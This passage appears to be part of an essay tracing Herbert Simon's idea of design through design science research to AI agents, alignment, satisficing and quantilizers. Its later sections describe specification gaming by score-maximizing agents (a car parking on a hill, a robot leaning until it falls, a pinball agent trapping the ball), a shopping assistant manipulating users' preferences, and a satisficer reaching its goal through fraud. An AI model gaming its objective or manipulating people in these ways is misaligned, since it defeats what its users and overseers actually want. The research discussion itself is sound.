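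Even a house designed for a single client may satisfy many of the architect's own preferences. Simon remarked in the 1973 paper that the more distinguished the architect, the less anyone expects the client to supply the constraints.

Simon gave a fuller answer in the Gaither lectures at Berkeley in 1980, one of which became the chapter on social planning in the second edition. In that chapter he asks who the client is. The question rarely comes up in everyday professional work, because architects, lawyers and doctors serve whoever hires them. As Carroll recounts, Simon thought this arrangement suited people of bounded rationality because it gave them clear, limited goals. But it becomes harder to defend as professionals' work has larger effects and they learn more about those effects. Psychiatrists, for example, have to consider their patients' families, and engineers the environment.

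Simon did not think that naming society as the client removed the planner's difficulty. Members of a society want different things, so a planner who claims to serve them all still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Simon also wrote that the people for whom others plan are "not passive instruments" but designers themselves, who try to use the system for their own ends. He compared social planning to a game in which the planners make a move and the people affected then make theirs. When a government tries to steady the economy, for example, firms and consumers may adjust their behavior in ways that cancel the policy's effect.

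A smaller example, which Carroll takes from Simon's chapter, shows how easily designers can misjudge what would be better. The U.S. State Department once replaced its teletypes with faster line printers because messages were piling up in a queue. The printers cleared the queue, but the officers at the country desks immediately had more messages than they could deal with, so the new situation was no improvement for them.

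Carroll welcomes the broader view but finds the comparison with a game too limited, because it gives users an active part only after the designers have made their move. In participatory design, a set of methods that began spreading from Europe in the 1970s, users help to set the goals from the start. Simon had been sympathetic to something like this in the first edition, where he suggested that many members of a community might take part in city planning, "if we have the wits to organize the process that way". But he didn't explain how to organize it or what to do when the participants disagree.

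This is consistent with Simon's view that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to want. But his definition would be clearer if it mentioned the client, as in "situations that the client prefers". That would at least make people ask who the client is, even if it didn't help them answer.

### Designing without final goals

Simon's most substantial revision concerns preferences that change during the work. His example is Pittsburgh, where he lived, which set out to rebuild its center, the Golden Triangle, after the Second World War. Simon thought the main effect of the first stage was to show that Pittsburgh could have an attractive, working center, which encouraged further building and changed residents' attitudes. He thought the architectural critics who argued over the looks of the result had largely missed the point. He also thought it beside the point to ask whether later stages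 matched the original plan, because each step had created a new situation from which to design again.

Simon concluded that the function of goals is "to motivate activity which in turn will generate new goals". He compared this kind of planning to painting in oils, in which each patch of color gives the painter an idea of what to do next. Schön described something similar in Quist's sketching. Simon regarded so-called final goals as criteria for choosing the conditions that planners will leave to their successors. He proposed leaving successors as many options as possible, avoiding commitments they can't reverse, and passing on more knowledge.

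Each step of such a process still fits the definition, because somebody devises a course of action toward a situation they prefer at the time, but the process as a whole may not. If nobody in 1946 was aiming at the Pittsburgh of 1980, nobody designed the city's overall change between those years, much as no farmer designed modern corn.

The definition is harder to apply when a design changes the preferences by which people judge it. Suppose 60 percent of a town's residents oppose a new ring road. The council builds it anyway, some of the opponents move away, people who like driving move in, and ten years later 60 percent are in favor. The road counts as a design either way, but whether the plan succeeded depends on which year's residents are asked, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

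Simon's advice to keep options open is useful here because it doesn't require anyone to guess what later residents will like. But it is still a preference, and following it can hurt some people more than others. Pittsburgh's renewal also cleared the Lower Hill, a largely Black neighborhood beside downtown, displacing about 8,000 people. The rebuilding may have led those who stayed to new goals, but the people who lost their homes had far fewer options than before.

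### Which edition the critics read

Some of Simon's defenders think his critics have attacked a position he later improved. Jude Chua Soo Meng made this argument about Schön in *Donald Schön, Herbert Simon and The Sciences of the Artificial* (2009), citing Simon's later material on designing without final goals. You and Hands (2019), in *A Reflection upon Herbert Simon's Vision of Design*, trace Simon's views through all three editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial* and recommend that design researchers return to the third.

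The defenders are right that someone who knows only the 1969 book will miss Simon's discussion of the client and of changing goals. But this doesn't explain all the criticism, because Galle cites the third edition. Dorst cites a 1992 printing, which must be of the second edition and so includes the chapter on social planning, though he concentrates on the 1973 paper. Both object mainly to the treatment of design as problem solving, which Simon kept in every edition. He said in the preface to the second edition that the Berkeley lectures had let him "amend and expand" his thesis, and in 1996 he wrote that newer research served to "confirm and extend the book's basic theses". He presented none of this as a retraction. The third edition therefore has one chapter in which the designer starts with a utility function and a later one in which the goals change.

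*Where Schön and Simon agree* (2022) finds the two men closer than their reputations suggest. On this reading, both believed that designers use practical reasoning suited to particular circumstances, unlike science's search for universal truths. One remaining difference is that Simon doesn't explain how people identify their changing goals, while Schön's answer is that people can see one thing as another. Galle repeats Schön's story of a team developing a synthetic paintbrush bristle, which made no progress until one member saw the brush as a kind of pump. The team could then apply what it knew about pumping to the way a brush delivers paint.

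Simon would probably have called this a change of representation, and he had admitted that nobody could explain how to find a good one. Schön couldn't fully explain it either. He wrote in 1990 that there was no adequate theory of how designers form and transform the structure of a problem, and "not even a serious contender."

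## Design science and AI agents, 1990s to 2026

### Design as a way of doing research

In the third edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), Simon reported progress on his complaint about professional schools. He wrote that a science of design had been emerging since the mid-1970s, and he thought the first edition had helped it along. His example was Carnegie Mellon, his own university, which set up a Design Research Center around 1975. The center's members studied how design works and brought their results into the university's courses. Simon gave computers much of the credit for making the subject respectable, because using a computer to help with design requires stating the theory precisely.

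Simon had wanted scientists to study how people design. Researchers in information systems, the field that studies how organizations use computers, adapted his idea. They proposed to design things themselves and learn from the results, which they called design science research. Salvatore March and Gerald Smith gave an early account in *Design and natural science research on information technology* (1995). In their scheme, natural scientists propose and justify theories, while design scientists build and evaluate artifacts. Artifacts include more than working systems. For a hospital's waiting list, an artifact could be a set of terms for describing patients' needs, a model of how beds fill up, a method for deciding who comes next, or a program that applies the method.

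*Design Science in Information Systems Research* (2004), which March later wrote with Alan Hevner and two other colleagues, sets out seven guidelines for such work. One describes design as a search for means to reach desired ends within the laws of the environment, which is close to Simon's account. The others go beyond his definition. For example, researchers must solve an unsolved problem or solve a known one more effectively, and they must evaluate the artifact rigorously.

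Even so, researchers in the field did little work of this kind. In *A Design Science Research Methodology for Information Systems Research* (2007), Peffers, Tuunanen and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the field had no agreed method and no template for presenting the results. They proposed six steps, which are easiest to understand through an actual study.

In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade and colleagues (2025) borrow Simon's idea of satisficing. Their artifact is SITAlign, a method for steering a language model while it writes an answer. Their work fits the steps of design science well, though they don't call it that.

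1. Identify the problem. People want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and sometimes funny or brief as well. Developers often combine scores for these qualities into a weighted total, but the right weights are hard to choose.
2. Define the objectives. SITAlign should make an answer as helpful as possible while keeping its harmlessness above a set threshold, without any retraining of the model.
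3. Design and develop the artifact. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step SITAlign takes the likeliest next tokens, estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be after each, and favors the better ones. It tries to give harmlessness only as much weight as the threshold requires.
4. Demonstrate it. The researchers ran SITAlign in three setups, including one with questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection for testing safety.
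5. Evaluate it. They had GPT-4 compare the answers with those from the best earlier method of this kind. On the PKU-SafeRLHF questions, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was higher by a margin of 22.3 percent, and it kept to the harmlessness threshold.
6. Communicate it. They published the algorithm and the results, along with a mathematical limit on how far it can fall short of the ideal solution.

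The threshold came from a preliminary test. A small open model wrote 20 answers to each question, and another model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers concluded that the score didn't need to go higher. That is reasonable if the remaining answers are mildly rude, but less so if they explain how to make a poison. The researchers also used GPT-4 both to set the threshold and to pick the winner, so the 22.3 percent reflects GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, which may differ from people's.

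SITAlign satisfices only on harmlessness, where it accepts any adequate level, and it maximizes helpfulness. It therefore has the same form as the diet problem, Simon's example of optimization.

Chehade and colleagues would have designed something in Simon's sense even if they had kept SITAlign to themselves. Their work also counts as research because other people can learn from it. *Design Science Research in Information Systems* (Vaishnavi, Kuechler and Duraisamy, 2025) defines research in general as activity that contributes to the understanding of a phenomenon. A doctor who works out a treatment for one patient is designing, and is also doing research if they test it on many patients and report when it works.

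Others can seldom use an artifact exactly as it stands. The figure of −12 means nothing to someone with a different scoring model, but they can use the more general finding that a threshold on one quality can leave more room to improve another. Tuunanen, Winter and vom Brocke (2024), in *Dealing with Complexity in Design Science Research*, describe design knowledge as statements that connect means with ends. The table of actions in GPS held knowledge of this kind. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports a further use of the threshold idea, on models that reason at length before answering. The concern was that steering a model toward maximum safety would make it too cautious to reason well. The method improved safety with two different scoring models, so the finding doesn't depend on one scorer.

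General advice can also be too vague to apply, a problem Roman Lukyanenko and Jeffrey Parsons (2020) call "design theory indeterminacy". For example, a reader told to "set a threshold" still has to find the number.

The second of the six steps is to set objectives, but the steps don't specify whose. Juhani Iivari, an information systems researcher, pointed out in 2007 that design science could serve a company's managers, its users or the information systems profession, and that these groups' interests may conflict. This is again the problem of who the client is, and it becomes harder when the designer is a machine.

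### Studying AI as an artifact

In a footnote, Simon disclaimed responsibility for choosing the word "artificial" and said that the phrase "artificial intelligence" had led him to it. Fifty years later, *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan et al., 2019) opened with his call for an "artificial" science and said it was following his vision. The paper proposed studying intelligent machines "not as engineering artefacts, but as a class of actors" with their own patterns of behavior and ecology. It borrowed much of its framework from the study of animals, where biologists ask how a behavior works, how it develops, what it is for and how it evolved.

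The network scientist Petter Holme admired the paper but thought it misread Simon. In *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon*, he argues that Simon meant "artificial" to cover everything people synthesize for a purpose, and that the book's main lesson is to study artifacts as designed things. He also doubts that biological analogies explain much. He thinks calling the bots on a social network an "ecosystem" is useful only if researchers can then borrow a method or a result from ecology. But he isn't sure of his position, and allows that societies of people and machines may become so biological that the distinction no longer matters.

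He is right about the word, but Simon would have liked part of what Rahwan and colleagues proposed, since Simon also studied systems from the outside by watching where they failed. Modern AI systems resemble corn more than clocks in that developers choose the training method and the score a system learns to raise, but don't write its inner workings, so they have to observe the result. Treating these systems as designed is still useful because it prompts us to ask whether they do what somebody wanted, a question biologists don't ask about birds.

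### Can an AI agent design?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. If a company asks one to organize its move to a new office, the agent might compare dates, find that the lease and the internet installation conflict, and draw up a schedule that avoids the conflict. This is design in Simon's sense, because the agent has devised a course of action for turning an existing situation into a preferred one.

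Simon's definition starts with "everyone", which normally means people, but he was willing to include machines. In the same lecture, he cited programs that designed motors and located warehouses as evidence that design could have an explicit theory. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong (2025) finds philosophers divided on whether artificial systems can act at all, and complains that most people take the answer for granted. He suggests examining both how a system works inside and how it behaves. A sceptic could say that the office agent only produces a schedule, and that only the person who asked for it has a goal.

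Under Simon's definition, it may matter little whether the agent wants the move to go well. An architect can design a house she would hate to live in, because the client's preferences are the ones that count. An agent with no preferences could likewise design for someone who has them, though it would still have to find out what they are.

AI researchers often infer what people prefer from what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this approach as part of a wider set of assumptions it calls "preferentism". Preferentism holds that people roughly maximize a utility function, that rational agents in general maximize expected utility, and that an AI system should therefore satisfy its user's preferences, or the combined preferences of everyone it serves.

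Their first objection comes partly from Simon, whom they cite on satisficing. A common model assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e<sup>βU</sup>, where U is its utility and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. Suppose a shopper buys the first decent loaf she passes. This is the white loaf by the door 95 times out of 100 and the rye at the back the other 5. With β set to 1, the model gives white bread a utility for her that is ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 units higher than rye's. But she may like rye better and not care enough to walk to the back, in which case her choices reflect the layout of the shop as well as her taste.

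Better models of human error only partly help an AI system infer people's preferences from their behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that the same behavior fits very different combinations of preferences and mistakes. It could even come from a person who always tries to get what she wants least. Favoring the simpler explanation doesn't rule this out, so the system needs some further assumption about how people make mistakes.

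They also object to using preferences as a target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and when those preferences change, as they often do, it is unclear which version an AI system should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. This resembles the arrangement Simon described among professionals, whose duties determine which goals they should consider and which they should leave alone.

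*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if an AI agent's success means satisfying the preferences people express, the agent can succeed by changing what they want. For example, a shopping assistant would score very well if it persuaded its user to like whatever was in stock. The ring road raised the same problem, but an AI agent can influence people individually and adjust its approach as it goes.

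A preferentist can reply that most people would rather not have an assistant manipulate them, and an agent that took this preference into account would stop doing it. This reply works where people have thought about the influence and would object to it, but it helps less with gradual changes that they would welcome afterward. Standards for a role don't fully avoid the problem either, because the people who negotiate them will disagree about what a good assistant should do, and somebody has to decide whose agreement is enough.

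In practice, companies write the standards. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them."

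This gives the agent several clients in a fixed order. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI also wants its models to consider the circumstances of anyone else affected and to follow relevant social and professional norms. To that extent, the Spec combines preferences with the standards of a role, though OpenAI wrote those standards itself instead of having everyone concerned negotiate them.

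The order determines who can overrule whom, but not how much an outsider's interests should count. If a landlord asks an agent to plan the largest rent increase the law allows, the tenant has no place in the order, and "care" could mean anything from a polite letter to a smaller increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one and mostly sound, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. They therefore don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

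### Is "good enough" safer?

Whoever the client is, the goal that an agent receives will probably leave something out. An agent that maximizes may then choose a plan that scores well only because of the omission. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example. A model can give three answers to a question, and a scoring system rates them partly on quality and partly on an irrelevant feature:

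| | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks trustworthy in ordinary use. But a maximizer always picks answer 3, the worst one.

A satisficer that accepts any score of at least 0.6 could do better. If it tries answers as often as the model normally produces them, it will stop at answer 1 about 96 percent of the time. This good result depends on the search order, because answer 3 also passes and a satisficer that tried it first would stop there. A "good enough" threshold doesn't exclude anything above it, so an agent told to raise at least $1,000 for a school can satisfy the goal with a bake sale or with a fraud that brings in $1 million.

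In *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, mentions another way this could go wrong. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do the work, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a minimum standard.

The paper MIRI was announcing, by its researcher Jessica Taylor, offered a more careful version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for example what a person might do in the same situation and how likely each action is. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

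In the example with three answers, the model's ordinary behavior can serve as the trusted distribution:

| Rule | Chance of answer 3 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavior (q = 1) | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.40 |

A moderate quantilizer does better than both ordinary behavior and the maximizer. Lowering q first removes the mediocre answer 2, then makes the misleading answer 3 increasingly likely.

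Taylor's guarantee holds because keeping only a fraction q of the distribution makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it would do, so it is also at most 1/q times as large. If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 0.01. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top tenth.

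Carey (2019) argues in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this guarantee assumes the effects omitted from the score can do unlimited harm but only limited good. If they can also do unlimited good, large benefits in the trusted distribution can offset large harms, and a quantilizer may select the harms without the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

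The guarantee also covers only a single choice. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh at each of three steps could make a particular disastrous sequence 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Choosing once among whole plans would be safer, but then someone has to supply a trusted distribution of those plans. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ask in *Embedded Agency* (2019) where such distributions would come from. They also worry that a quantilizer has no special reason to ensure that the agents it builds are quantilizers too. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will avoid handing a problem to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. But programmers hand problems to optimizing software every day, so this would be fairly normal under a distribution based on what they do.

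Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the trusted distribution. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but its score rewarded being far to the right. An agent trained to maximize the score parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, so the maximizing agent leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizing agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. Quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three tasks but clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied. Carey's programs learned the distribution from a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated true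 quantilizers.

Language-model developers already use methods similar to quantilization. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a post about quantilizers, points out that sampling N answers and taking the best is simpler and almost as good. Doing so makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so ten samples give the same limit as q = 0.1. Developers also commonly penalize a model during training for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

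*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes both techniques in a small mathematical model. When rare, poor outputs were scored too highly, weakening the penalty first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as the penalty was weakened further. When an already common output was scored too highly, both techniques made things worse from the start. This doesn't contradict Taylor's result, since a limit of ten times the original harm still allows severe harm when the original harm is large. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe unless the goal contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A suitably chosen imperfect goal can still improve on present performance if the agent stays close enough to a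 familiar range of behavior.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists satisficers and quantilizers among possible safeguards but rejects both as unlikely to be worth using, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and not only the dangerous parts. For example, if people would think of a certain plan one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose it at most one time in 100,000, whether the plan is a fraud or a cure for a disease.
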